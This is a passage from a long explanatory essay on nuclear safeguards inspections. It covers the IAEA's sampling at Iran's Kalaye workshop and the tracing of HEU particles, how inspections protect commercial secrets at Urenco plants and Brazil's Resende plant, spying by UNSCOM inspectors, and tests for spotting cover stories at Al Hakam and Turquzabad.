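- Uranium dioxide has a density of about 11 grams per cubic centimetre, so the particle weighs about 6 × 10⁻¹² grams, or 6 picograms.
- Uranium makes up about 88% of that weight, or 5 picograms.
- A mole of uranium weighs about 238 grams and contains 6.02 × 10²³ atoms, so the particle holds about 13 billion uranium atoms.

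About 90 million of those atoms would be U-235 in natural uranium, compared with about 4.6 billion in uranium enriched to 36%. If the instrument registered only one atom in a hundred, it would still count about 900,000 U-235 atoms in the natural particle and 46 million in the enriched one. Even an isotope that made up 0.1% of the uranium would produce about 130,000 counts, with a random error of around 0.3%.

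The IAEA divides important samples among several laboratories, many of them run by member states. The laboratories receive coded samples, and the IAEA tests their work with blanks and with particles of known composition. If several laboratories get the same result, contamination in one of them is unlikely to be the cause, and the inspected state cannot easily blame a hostile government. In 2003 the IAEA had several laboratories analyze the samples from Natanz.

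Isotope measurements show what kind of uranium a particle contains but not how the particle got into the room, because one from a centrifuge that ran there can look the same as one that arrived on a second-hand part.

### Why cleaning and rebuilding often fail

The rebuilding at Kalaye made it less likely that inspectors would find anything, but removing every trace of uranium is very difficult. One milligram of uranium dioxide can form about 170 million particles one micrometre across. If cleaners removed 99.99% of them, about 17,000 would remain, and a laboratory can get a clear result from just a few.

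UF6 also spreads easily. A little gas can escape whenever someone disconnects a cylinder or opens a pipe, and it reacts with moist air to form fine particles that drift before settling, including in cracks, ducts and cable trays. Workers who knock down a wall stir up old dust and spread it to rooms that nobody thinks of cleaning, while paint and plaster may cover the dust without removing it.

Equipment also carries contamination to the next site. Iran had moved balancing machines, which check whether rotors spin evenly, from Kalaye to Farayand Technique, a subsidiary near Esfahan. Inspectors later found particles containing 36% U-235, mainly on these machines and in one room at Kalaye.

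Rebuilding can still remove traces of uranium, especially if workers take out floors and wall linings instead of covering them. Clean samples from Kalaye would therefore have been weak evidence for Iran's account. Rebuilding did much less to weaken a positive result, because building work does not enrich uranium and could at most bring in contaminated dust from somewhere else.

### The Kalaye results and the October letter

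On 16 September 2003, about five weeks after the sampling, the IAEA gave Iranian representatives the results. The dust from Kalaye contained HEU and LEU particles inconsistent with the nuclear material Iran had declared.

Iranian officials had already faced a similar result at Natanz. Inspectors had taken baseline samples there before Iran introduced any declared nuclear material, so they should have found no enriched uranium. But samples from the plant's chemical traps, which catch stray UF6, contained HEU, and the IAEA told Iran about the result on 11 June. In August, Iranian officials said the particles must have come in on imported centrifuge parts. This explanation was incompatible with a home-grown programme, but it let Iran keep denying that it had tested centrifuges with uranium.

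The same explanation could account for the particles at Kalaye, where Iran said its engineers had assembled centrifuges. A contaminated rotor can leave enriched uranium dust on a workbench even if nobody ever feeds gas into the rotor. The samples proved that enriched uranium had been in the workshop, at least as dust, and that Iran's declarations did not account for it, but not that Iran had enriched uranium there or run a centrifuge on UF6.

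The IAEA had good reason to take the contamination explanation seriously because it had recently checked a similar one. Inspectors had found undeclared depleted uranium, which has less U-235 than natural uranium, at the Tehran research reactor and a nearby laboratory. Iran suggested that shielded containers from abroad had carried some of it in. The IAEA compared the particles with samples from the countries that had supplied the containers, and concluded in August 2003 that the particles could have come from those countries.

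That summer, samples also exposed Iran's false denial that it had made UF4, the compound from which it makes UF6. In July, analysis of waste from a Tehran laboratory showed depleted UF4, although Iran had declared no such material. On 19 August Iran acknowledged that it had made some in laboratory experiments, using uranium it had earlier reported to the IAEA as lost in processing.

By October, Iranian officials knew that a laboratory result could disprove what they had told inspectors, and they had until the end of the month to meet the Board's demands. On 16 October Hassan Rohani, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told ElBaradei that Iran had decided to disclose all its nuclear activities within a week. The IAEA did not report why Iran changed course. The samples and the deadline probably both mattered, but the public record does not show which mattered more.

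Aghazadeh's letter, dated 21 October, reached the IAEA two days later. In it, Iran admitted to "a limited number of tests, using small amounts of UF6" at Kalaye. In the new account that Iranian officials gave in the letter and in discussions with the experts over the following days, Iran had followed the 1998 test with xenon by running several series of tests with UF6 between 1999 and 2002, reaching an enrichment of 1.2% U-235 in the last series. Iran also admitted in the letter to a laser enrichment programme and to separating a small amount of plutonium.

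Some evidence supported the new account. The IAEA interviewed the man who had run the centrifuge research from 1992 to 2001, and he produced his personal notebooks, but there were no detailed technical reports or records of the nuclear material. Iran also disclosed that its scientists had used mass spectrometers bought in 1976 to measure isotopes in samples from the Kalaye experiments, while officials denied that there was any such material to measure. The IAEA concluded that the equipment used there in 1999 and 2000 was suitable for separating isotopes on a pilot scale, which made the workshop a facility under the safeguards agreement.

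The new account was also incomplete. Iran described it as a "complete centrifuge R&D chronology", but it left out the P-2, a more advanced centrifuge for which Iran had drawings and had tested rotors. Iran acknowledged this work in January 2004, after the IAEA asked about it. Iranian officials said they had forgotten to include it because they were short of time. The IAEA found this "difficult to comprehend", because Iran had moved all the P-2 equipment to another site only a few months before writing the letter.

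### Whether Iran could have made the HEU itself

On 1 November 2003 Iranian officials told the IAEA that they had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2% in centrifuges, and that the highly enriched uranium therefore could not be theirs.

If the 1.2% figure was true, the conclusion followed. Each stage of a cascade multiplies the ratio of U-235 to U-238. That ratio is about 1 to 140 in natural uranium and about 1 to 82 at 1.2% U-235, so the best test at Kalaye had raised it by a factor of about 1.7. At 36%, the ratio is about 1 to 1.8, or 79 times the natural ratio. To reach that level, Iran would have had to repeat the increase a little over eight times, each time starting with the product of the previous round. Reaching 54%, another level that inspectors found, would have taken between nine and ten rounds.

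The small amount of UF6 is a weaker argument. The missing 1.9 kilograms contained about 9 grams of U-235, which could have yielded at most about 25 grams of uranium enriched to 36%. That is far too little for a weapon, but inspectors can detect a few picograms, so a tiny experiment that enriched uranium well beyond 1.2% could still have left HEU dust for them to find.

So the argument depended on whether Iran was telling the truth about the 1.2%. Iran had already understated what it achieved with lasers. In 2003 it said its laser equipment could enrich uranium to 3% U-235 or slightly more. In May 2004 Iranian officials told the IAEA that the average had been 8% to 9%, with some samples at about 15%. They attributed the higher levels to early experiments to tune the equipment. The quantities were only milligrams, but the case shows why the IAEA could not accept a declared maximum without checking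 it.

The particles' U-236 content provided a better test of Iran's account. Natural uranium contains practically no U-236, an isotope that forms when U-235 absorbs a neutron in a reactor. A centrifuge can concentrate U-236 already in the gas, but it cannot create any. The IAEA found U-236 in the particles with about 54% U-235, so whoever made that HEU had used some uranium that had been in a reactor. Iran said the UF6 it imported in 1991 was natural, and wipe samples from the cylinders supported this. Tests with that gas could not have produced the 54% particles, whatever enrichment they reached. Iran could in principle have run other tests with undeclared uranium, so the IAEA also needed to find out where the HEU had been made.

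### Tracing the HEU to its source

In October 2003 Iran gave the IAEA a list of its imported and domestically made centrifuge parts, and inspectors took samples from all the major ones. If the HEU had come in on imported parts, those parts should have carried the same kinds of particles as the buildings where Iran had kept them.

An unnamed diplomat quoted in Dawn's *HEU traces found in Iran* stressed how little material there was: "There is no quantity, absolutely, only individual particles." The diplomat also said that the particles were on imported equipment. That was true of some of them, but by February 2004 the IAEA had three results that Iran's explanation did not fit well:

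- Imported parts carried both LEU and HEU, while parts made in Iran carried mostly LEU. If all the contamination had rubbed off imported parts, the mixture should have been more alike.
- The kinds of uranium at Kalaye differed from those at Natanz, although Iran blamed the same imported parts for both.
- Particles with 36% U-235 came almost entirely from one room at Kalaye. Imported parts carried only negligible traces of them.

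The concentration of uranium enriched to 36% U-235 was the most serious of these. The IAEA reported in June 2004 that the amount in the room and on the relocated balancing machine suggested that more than trace quantities had once been present. It concluded that the centrifuge parts were probably not the source. Uranium at this enrichment is typical of the fuel for certain research reactors outside Iran. Some other piece of equipment may have arrived contaminated, or Iran may have handled a small amount of such uranium without declaring it, which would have been much more serious.

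The IAEA could not settle the question with samples from Iran alone, because it needed to know what kinds of uranium the parts had picked up before they arrived. Iran said it did not know where they had been made. Arms Control Today reported that Iran traced them to the procurement network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani nuclear scientist. The IAEA's reports did not name Pakistan and referred only to a supplier state. According to Iran Watch's *Director General Mohamed ElBaradei Claims Steady Progress in Understanding Iran's Nuclear Program*, ElBaradei cautioned that this term did not imply that Pakistan's government had known of the sales.

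Early in 2004 the IAEA asked the supplier state to let it take samples where the parts were believed to have originated. By June the state had shared its laboratory results but had not let the IAEA take any samples. The state said it could not plausibly be the source of all the contamination, partly because the particles in Iran contained significantly more U-236 than its own material. The IAEA could not rely on this claim without checking it, because a government whose territory had supplied a secret enrichment programme had reasons to play down the connection.

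By September 2004 the evidence had moved in Iran's favour. Inspectors had found the 54% particles on the surfaces of imported parts, which supported Iran's explanation for them. The IAEA reported that most of the HEU at Kalaye and Natanz "correlates reasonably" with the HEU on imported parts. It had also modelled the enrichment process in a possible country of origin, and now considered it plausible that Iran had not made the HEU at either site. This left open whether Iran had made HEU somewhere else.

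Several results remained unexplained. The 54% particles had also been found in a chemical trap at Natanz before the plant began operating, and it was unclear how dust from the surface of a part would have got there. The IAEA still did not know why the room at Kalaye contained so much 36% uranium. The supplier state now said that some of Iran's imported parts might have come from elsewhere. That could explain some of the mismatches, but it would also give the IAEA another supply route to trace.

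In May 2005 Pakistan sent centrifuge parts to Vienna, where the IAEA could take its own samples and compare the particles found in Iran directly with equipment from the suspected source. In September 2005 the agency reported that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's statement that most of the HEU was of foreign origin. It had not reached a definite conclusion about all of the contamination, and the origin of the LEU remained especially uncertain.

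Iran first blamed the HEU on contaminated imported parts in August 2003, while it was still denying that it had tested centrifuges with UF6. For about two months, Iranian officials gave inspectors a largely correct explanation of the HEU while lying about the tests. If the IAEA had treated the false denial as proof that the HEU was Iranian, it would have made an accusation that later evidence mostly contradicts. But it might never have learned about the tests if it had accepted contamination as an answer to everything.

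The LEU was harder to trace because it had two possible sources. Imported parts carried some LEU, and Iran's own tests had produced LEU with up to 1.2% U-235. After further talks in Tehran in January 2006, the IAEA (2006) was still investigating the source of the LEU particles and some of the HEU particles.

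## How nuclear inspections protect genuine commercial secrets

Iran could have asked the IAEA to keep inspectors from seeing parts of the Kalaye workshop. Centrifuge makers in other countries had raised concerns about protecting commercial secrets since the 1970s. A company can spend years finding a rotor or bearing that lasts, and a close look at it would save a rival, or a government with a secret weapons programme, much of that time. Abdul Qadeer Khan, whose network later supplied Iran, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. The IAEA therefore has its own reasons for not wanting inspectors to learn how the machines work inside.

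### Secrecy under Iran's safeguards agreement

Article 5 of the agreement that the IAEA published in 1974 requires inspectors to protect industrial secrets and forbids the IAEA to pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person. The IAEA may still give specific details to its Board, and to staff who need them for safeguards work, but only as far as the work requires.

Other articles limit what the IAEA learns. Article 8 allows it to ask only for the minimum information it needs. Article 46 lets Iran request a special "material balance area" around a commercially sensitive step. Inspectors account for all the uranium that enters and leaves this area by weighing and analysing it at the boundary, so the operator can keep the step itself private. If 100 kilograms go in and 99.9 come out, the inspectors can seek an explanation for the missing 100 grams without needing a drawing of the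 machine.

Article 76(d) covers "unusual circumstances" in which Iran decides it must restrict access for longer. Iran and the IAEA must then promptly find a way for the agency to do its job despite the restriction, and the Director General must report each such arrangement to the Board. The IAEA's guidance for states gives a natural disaster or a nuclear accident as examples, so a permanent trade secret would not fit the provision well.

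Most of these protections depend on the state having declared the plant. To get a special area around a secret process at Kalaye, Iran would have had to admit that there was uranium in the workshop to account for.

### Managed access and its central rule

In 1997, the IAEA's Board approved a more general rule in the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), the template for the protocols that individual states sign (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' NPT briefing book, 2026). Under Article 7, a state may ask for managed access to prevent the spread of information useful to weapons builders, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect "proprietary or commercially sensitive information". The IAEA must then make arrangements with the state, but these "shall not preclude the Agency from conducting activities necessary to provide credible assurance" that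 the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

A state may limit what inspectors see as long as they can still answer their question, so how much it can hide depends on the question. The owner could cover every machine in a room and still let inspectors wipe the ventilation grilles to find out whether uranium has been there, but the same covers could prevent them from learning whether the machines are centrifuges. The IAEA's guidance gives the example of a fixed route that keeps inspectors away from dangerous areas but still lets them understand what the building is for.

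Article 7 doesn't name anyone to decide what is "necessary" when the two sides disagree. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, a guide for the US Department of Energy, warn that if an operator hides too much, the IAEA could take the case to the national authorities and its Board. Typically, they write, inspectors announce a second visit after the two sides have clarified the limits.

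The protocol leaves little time for this kind of argument. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a place on a site that inspectors are already visiting. A state may identify sensitive places in advance, when it submits its declaration. The protocol makes this optional, although Durst and colleagues treat it as a requirement.

Article 6(d) also sets the order of work at places that the state has not declared and the IAEA has chosen itself. Inspectors first take environmental samples, and they may look around only if the results don't resolve the question. This helps an owner protect a design, because the dust on a sampling cloth reveals very little about the shape of a machine.

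At Kalaye, where no protocol applied, Iran reversed this order by letting inspectors look around before it let them take samples. By its own account, Iran had already dismantled the test equipment, so looking around would reveal little, but samples could reveal uranium.

### How commercial centrifuge plants admitted inspectors

Governments and inspectorates took more than a decade to agree on inspections of commercial centrifuge plants, largely because of disputes over access to sensitive areas. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) describes the delay using documents released by the British, American and German governments. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors asked to enter Urenco's plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and were refused. They could go around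 the outside, but from there they could not assure anyone that the operator was not diverting uranium or enriching it to a higher level.

The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which began around 1980, brought together the three Urenco countries, the United States, Japan and Australia, along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. The Urenco governments had trouble agreeing even among themselves. By late 1981, according to Walker, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal over Almelo.

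The project settled on limited access to the cascade halls, where the centrifuges stand, on dates the operator can't predict. According to Durst and colleagues, inspectors usually visit 4 to 14 times a year and enter within about two hours of notifying the national authorities. The delay gives staff time to put away sensitive documents and parts, but probably not to rebuild a cascade's pipework and hide the evidence.

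Inside the plant, inspectors can follow agreed routes that keep the sensitive technology out of view. The centrifuge casings provide much of the protection by hiding the rotors, the bearings and the scoops that draw off the gas. Durst and colleagues state that the IAEA does not need to verify these internal details. They also advise designers to conceal instrument displays that would reveal how the operator runs the process.

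The inspectors can still check several things:

- They look for extra valves, pipes or cylinders through which someone could feed in or remove UF6 without declaring it.
- They trace the header pipes, which carry gas to and from the machines, to see whether the operator has linked cascades in series to reach a higher enrichment.
- They measure radiation from the gas through the pipe walls to find out whether it contains HEU.
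- They weigh and sample the cylinders of uranium going into and out of the plant. The IAEA's guidance for designers of enrichment plants gives a target of verifying at least 20% of this flow, chosen at random.

Inspectors compare the pipework with reference photographs to spot changes. The photographs are sensitive too, so they normally stay at the plant in a locked enclosure that carries both the IAEA's seal and the national authority's. Neither side can open it alone without breaking the other's seal.

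This approach has weaknesses. The IAEA aims to detect the production of a bomb's worth of HEU within a month. Fourteen visits a year average one every 26 days, but four a year leave gaps of about three months. The IAEA acknowledges that some plants could make that much HEU faster than it once assumed. Since 1996 it has also used environmental sampling in the halls, which can reveal enrichment above the declared level without giving inspectors a better view of the machines. According to Durst and colleagues, operators seldom let inspectors sample the gas itself in the halls.

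To protect commercial secrets, the IAEA prefers restricting inspectors' routes to covering equipment. Its guidance allows curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors out of a location would not protect the secret well enough. In 2004, it had a long dispute with Brazil over such covers.

### Brazil's hidden centrifuges at Resende

A Brazilian state company had a new enrichment plant at Resende, about 100 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro. The navy had designed its centrifuges. Brazil had declared the plant, and the head of its nuclear energy commission said it had sent the IAEA blueprints and design information before construction, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). The plant had not yet started enriching uranium.

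Inspectors who visited a Brazilian enrichment plant in the spring of 2004 found parts of the site and its equipment hidden. Brazilian officials openly admitted this, saying that their equipment was up to 30% more efficient than earlier technology and that competitors could steal the design if inspectors saw it. Arms Control Today's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites* reports that Brazil offered inspectors tests of the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and of the surrounding area.

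The secret was in the centrifuge's design, which Brazil maintained used two magnetic bearings instead of one, according to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*. Brazilian officials reportedly worried that two hours' notice would be too short to shield the sensitive parts. The IAEA wanted to see the centrifuges to confirm that Brazil was not diverting anything or enriching uranium to weapons grade, and it made similar demands at plants elsewhere.

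*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, which set out the critics' case in *Science* in October 2004, argued that checking only what entered and left would not be enough, because a screen could hide a connection to an undeclared supply of uranium. Suppose the operator declares 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium going in, and 128 kilograms enriched to 3.5% U-235 coming out along with 872 kilograms of waste at 0.3%. These figures balance, and they would still balance if another 200 kilograms went through the same machines in hidden pipes.

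Inspectors might notice that the plant was producing below capacity, but only if they knew the capacity of its machines, which was part of what Brazil wanted to keep secret. The article assumes that the first part of the plant could perform 20,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment output) a year, and that one bomb takes about 3,500. If the machines did 30% more than inspectors assumed, the extra 6,000 units would be enough for a bomb every year. This is a worst case, because Brazil would also have needed hidden pipes, a hidden stock of uranium and a way of enriching it to weapons grade.

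The article also suggested that Brazil had a different motive, to hide where its design came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, whom German authorities wanted to prosecute for selling blueprints to Iraq. The article cites evidence that he had helped Brazil too. Squassoni and Fite report similar rumours, but also that Brazil insisted the technology was entirely Brazilian. If the critics were right, Brazil's commercial explanation was at least partly a pretext. But a copied design would not mean that Brazil was making bombs, and the IAEA could check for diversion without establishing who had invented the bearings.

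By October the IAEA was no longer asking for "total and unrestricted access", according to Brazil's nuclear commission. On 19 October, three inspectors came to find out whether the restrictions would hinder their work. Brazil had agreed to show them the pipes and valves while keeping other components behind panels, according to Arms Control Today's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. Inspectors returned on 16 November. Nine days later, ElBaradei announced an agreement in principle that would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets, Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reported.

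The exact terms are known only from secondary accounts. Squassoni and Fite write that Brazil could apparently cover the bearings in the first module, a group of four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules so that the casings themselves would hide the bearings, as they do in other plants. The IAEA also planned extra surveillance where uranium gas entered and left the cascades. Together with the visible pipes and valves, this addressed much of the worry about a hidden supply without revealing the bearings, though it couldn't rule out everything behind the panels.

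The arrangement seems to have lasted. When Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006, an IAEA spokesperson said the agreed measures would meet the agency's requirements, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN to monitor Brazil uranium-enrichment plant* (2006). In December 2025, ABACC, the joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency, trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA in procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, partly at Resende.

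Unlike Iran at Kalaye, Brazil had told the IAEA what its Resende plant was, and the two sides argued about how inspectors would see it. Brazil also proposed other tests on the uranium. Iran denied that Kalaye was a nuclear facility, cited its legal rights and missing keys rather than a trade secret, and refused the one test that could find uranium.

Delay also affected Brazil and Iran differently. Brazil wanted to start its plant but couldn't put uranium in until it had an agreement with the IAEA, so every month of argument held up its own project. Iran lost little by waiting because it had already moved its programme out of Kalaye.

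Some diplomats feared that concessions to Brazil would help Iran. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* pointed out that the NPT gave no legal ground for treating the two countries differently. But the precedent was fairly narrow. Iran could have cited the Resende concessions to ask for covers over the bearings at Natanz, but not to justify a locked building at an undeclared site.

### When inspectors are also spies

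*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* doubted that Brazil feared a leak, since the IAEA had a long history of keeping commercial secrets. The known thefts of centrifuge designs, by Khan and allegedly by Schaab, also involved people who worked in the industry, not inspectors. But an owner has reasons to worry even if most inspectors are honest. An inspector can memorise a design and carry nothing out, and the owner may never find out. A stolen design, like the stolen weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces), can't be taken back. Inspectors who know enough to understand a centrifuge may also come from countries whose companies sell centrifuges or enriched uranium.

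The strongest support for this fear comes from Iraq in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors and continued to pay them. Because Iraq was hiding evidence, UNSCOM sought help from national intelligence services and began listening to Iraqi communications to find out what Iraq was moving.

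In January 1999, the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather intelligence for itself. In March, the *Post* reported, citing American officials and documents, that American intelligence had hidden antennas in the relay stations for UNSCOM's monitoring cameras and had intercepted Iraqi military communications without telling the commission. Iraq had been accusing the inspectors of spying for years, and the accusation had some basis even though Iraq had concealed a biological weapons programme from them until 1995.

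In December 1998, shortly before the first of these reports, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. Their targets included the security forces that protected Saddam Hussein, which UNSCOM had investigated because it suspected them of hiding weapons. A government under threat of attack could reasonably fear that an inspection would help an enemy choose targets. Iran had particular reason to consider this risk in February 2003, when the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, but it did not give the risk as its reason for closing Kalaye to inspectors.

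The Iraqi case is less useful as evidence about trade secrets because the United States was after military communications. Covering machinery would not have stopped the antennas, which arrived with monitoring equipment that Iraq had to accept. An inspected party therefore needs some control over the devices that inspectors bring or install, as well as over what they see. Cooperation with intelligence agencies is hard to avoid altogether, because the IAEA also depends on governments for much of its information about secret sites.

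### Protections against spying and their limits

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. The IAEA's inspectors were already its own officials. The agency's statute forbids staff to take instructions from outside the agency or to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. Article 15 of the Model Additional Protocol also requires the agency to maintain rules to protect confidential information, including conditions of employment and procedures for handling breaches. The agency's Board must approve these rules and review them periodically.

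Confidentiality rules deter leaks but can't undo them. Article 17 of Iran's safeguards agreement allows Iran to claim against the IAEA for damage under international law, but to win, Iran would presumably have to show that the secret had leaked through an inspection rather than through a supplier or employee. Inspectors also have immunities under Article 10, which could make them difficult to prosecute.

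Iran can reject individual inspectors. The IAEA must give Iran each candidate's qualifications, nationality and other details, and needs its consent before the person can work there. Iran can withdraw that consent later. Under the Model Additional Protocol, a state that doesn't respond within three months is considered to have accepted the inspector. This veto lets a state keep out a competitor's former engineer, but it's much less useful against someone who hides a connection to an intelligence service.

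States can also use the veto to weaken inspections. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board for possible action.

Iran may send escorts with the inspectors as long as the escorts don't delay or obstruct the work. Escorts can stop an inspector from taking unauthorised photographs or leaving the agreed route, but they can't control what the inspector remembers.

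The confidentiality rules also allow some information to reach other governments. The IAEA may give specific details to its Board, which consists of representatives of 35 member states. ElBaradei's reports on Kalaye went to the Board in 2003 and are now public. An honest owner under suspicion might have to accept similar exposure before the IAEA could clear the owner.

Keeping information at the plant avoids some of these problems. Inspectors can read sensitive drawings there, leave their reference photographs under joint seal, and measure the enrichment of gas inside a pipe without taking any away. But their instruments may record more than the inspectors need. Durst and colleagues describe a laser scanner that inspectors use to check that a plant matches its declared design. It also captures intricate details of the equipment, so the scans need controls as strict as those on the original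 drawings.

Wipe samples still have to leave the country for particle analysis. The laboratories receive them labelled with codes that hide their origin, but the operator has to trust the IAEA to protect the record of which code belongs to which site.

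## Telling a genuine commercial explanation from a false one

If inspectors offer to stay away from a trade secret, an owner who really has one has less to fear from the inspection. The offer does not help an owner who is hiding a forbidden activity, because that activity is what the inspectors are looking for. Inspectors can therefore learn from how an owner responds to the offer, as well as from the site itself. They can seldom be certain, and some cover stories have been much more convincing than the one at Kalaye.

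### Five tests

One test is whether the equipment, staff, purchases and customers fit the stated business. A watchmaker needs small lathes, people who can use them, a supply of springs and glass, and shops that sell the watches. People outside the company can confirm most of this. Nobody has shown a watch that Kalaye made or identified a customer. The balancing machines and imported parts suited centrifuge work, and the missing UF6 did not fit Iran's narrower claim that staff there had never handled uranium.

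Inspectors can also check whether the account changes as evidence arrives. A change isn't damning in itself, because honest people correct their mistakes. It is more worrying if each revision adds only what inspectors have just found. Iran revised its account of Kalaye in August and October 2003, after experts and then laboratories had contradicted it, though in October it also disclosed plutonium work that the Kalaye samples had not revealed.

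A secrecy claim is easier to believe if it names a particular secret. At Resende, Brazil said it wanted to protect its centrifuge bearings, so inspectors could work out which views to give up. An owner who says only that everything is confidential gives inspectors nothing to plan around or check. At Kalaye, Iranian officials cited missing keys and legal duties but did not name a secret.

Once inspectors know what commercial secret the owner wants to protect, they can offer a compromise that protects it and still answers their question. The owner may have good reasons to reject a first offer, so a rejection is strong evidence of a false explanation only if the terms cover the stated concern. Wiping the walls at Kalaye for samples would have revealed almost nothing about the design of any machine, but Iran refused to allow it until August.

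The last test is whether the site changes after the request. Companies move and rebuild, so it helps to know whether the owner had ordered the work or applied for a permit before the request. At Kalaye, Iran altered the premises considerably before it allowed samples, and apparently did some of the work after inspectors had seen the whole workshop in May.

### Al Hakam, the animal-feed plant

Al Hakam, about 60 kilometres south-west of Baghdad, was Iraq's largest biological weapons factory. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told UNSCOM, the UN weapons commission, that the plant made a protein supplement for chicken feed and a bacterial insecticide. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *New Era Threat Iraq's Biological Weapons*, the products Iraq showed as proof were professionally made, and inspectors needed four more years to establish what the plant was for.

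Iraq ran a real business at Al Hakam as cover. Several sources told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that Iraq did the insecticide work there between 1991 and 1996 to justify keeping the equipment. An inspector who checked only that Al Hakam had a product would have accepted the explanation.

The details fitted less well. Former inspectors described them in The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze*:

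- The only chickens they saw at the feed plant were three scrawny ones.
- The fermenters held 2,000 or 5,000 litres. Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's biological weapons team, said that most makers of this kind of protein scoff at anything under 100,000.
- Much of the equipment, and the whole biotechnology team, had come from Salman Pak, a known biological weapons site.
- The bacteria in a sample of the insecticide lacked the toxin crystals that kill insects. The particles were also so fine that they would drift a long way downwind, which is a fault in a crop spray and an advantage in a weapon.
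- The plant's monthly records contained calculations that were mathematically wrong.

The building plans were odd too. *Al Hakam / Al Hakum*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of UN reports, describes a costly system that filtered the air entering and leaving the animal house. Iraq said this was to stop animal diseases from spreading. A supplier indicated that Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratories, which Iraq denied. When UNSCOM asked for the laboratory building's ventilation plan, Iraqi officials said that particular page had been lost. Iraq also claimed that it had meant Al Hakam to be one of the world's largest plants of its kind, but it could not produce any public announcement of the project, and no foreign contractor or supplier had ever visited.

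Inspectors who visited Iraq's Al Hakam plant in February 1995 disagreed about whether it was a weapons plant. The French and Russians argued that a weapons plant would need powerful ventilation to protect its workers, and Al Hakam had none. The Americans and British thought Iraq had left it out on purpose. Jonathan Tucker, who was on the team, believed that Iraq had knowingly put its staff at risk to avoid revealing the plant's purpose.

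This kind of reasoning is dangerous because if air filters in the plans and missing ventilation in the building both count as evidence of weapons, neither finding can clear the owner. UNSCOM resolved the problem by finding evidence elsewhere. Its chairman, Rolf Ekéus, asked governments for their records of exports to Iraq. These showed that Iraq had ordered a high-power ventilator of the kind the French and Russians had in mind, and interviews established that Iraq had intended it for Al Hakam but had not installed it.

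The export records also showed how much growth medium, the food for bacteria, Iraq had bought. UNSCOM's attempt in autumn 1994 to match the purchases to known uses had already strengthened its suspicions, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the Iraq war. Inspectors could find only 22 of the 42 tons. Iraq said it had used the other 20 in medical tests, but one former inspector said no hospital could use that much in a lifetime. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin. In August the head of its weapons programmes defected, and Iraq then admitted that it had been making weapons. UNSCOM supervised the plant's demolition in 1996.

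Iraq had lost a war and had no right to keep UNSCOM out, so the tests that depend on refusals and compromises were of little use at Al Hakam. Comparing purchases with the stated business was decisive, because Iraq had to buy abroad and could not alter its suppliers' records. Iraq did try to mislead suppliers at the time of purchase, and falsified an end-user certificate (the buyer's declaration of where goods will go) for a fermenter that it installed at Al Hakam.

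### Turquzabad, the carpet cleaner's

In September 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was keeping nuclear equipment in a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. Three days later Press TV, Iran's state-run English-language channel, published a report from the site. According to Kelsey Davenport, an arms control analyst, the report said the site had been a carpet-cleaning facility and had stood vacant for three years. As with the watch factory, the best-known version of the cover story comes from the media rather than from a published statement to the IAEA.

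The first test gave evidence against the carpet-cleaning story. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues, in *Revealed Emptying of the Iranian Atomic Warehouse at Turquz Abad*, checked Israel's description against commercial satellite images and found that the site did not look like a carpet-cleaning factory. They also found that Iran had begun emptying the warehouse after Israel revealed, earlier in 2018, that it had seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. The removal began before the IAEA asked to see the warehouse, so an inspector who only compared the site before and after that request would have missed the start of it.

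IAEA inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found traces of processed uranium. AFP's *IAEA inspectors gain access to one of two Iran sites* (2020) says the agency reported in September 2020 that the results were "not inconsistent" with Iran's information about where the particles might have come from, but that other findings needed explaining. Two months later the agency was still pressing Iran for a credible account, according to The Algemeiner's *IAEA and US Pressure Iran Over Uranium Particles at ‘Atomic Warehouse’* (2020).

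In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had used Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 to store nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both, left over from a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s (main findings quoted in The Jakarta Post, *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, 2025). Some of it came from Varamin, which the IAEA assessed to be a pilot plant for uranium conversion. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, add that Iran had packed the Varamin equipment into 13 containers by level of contamination and considered five of them "essential".

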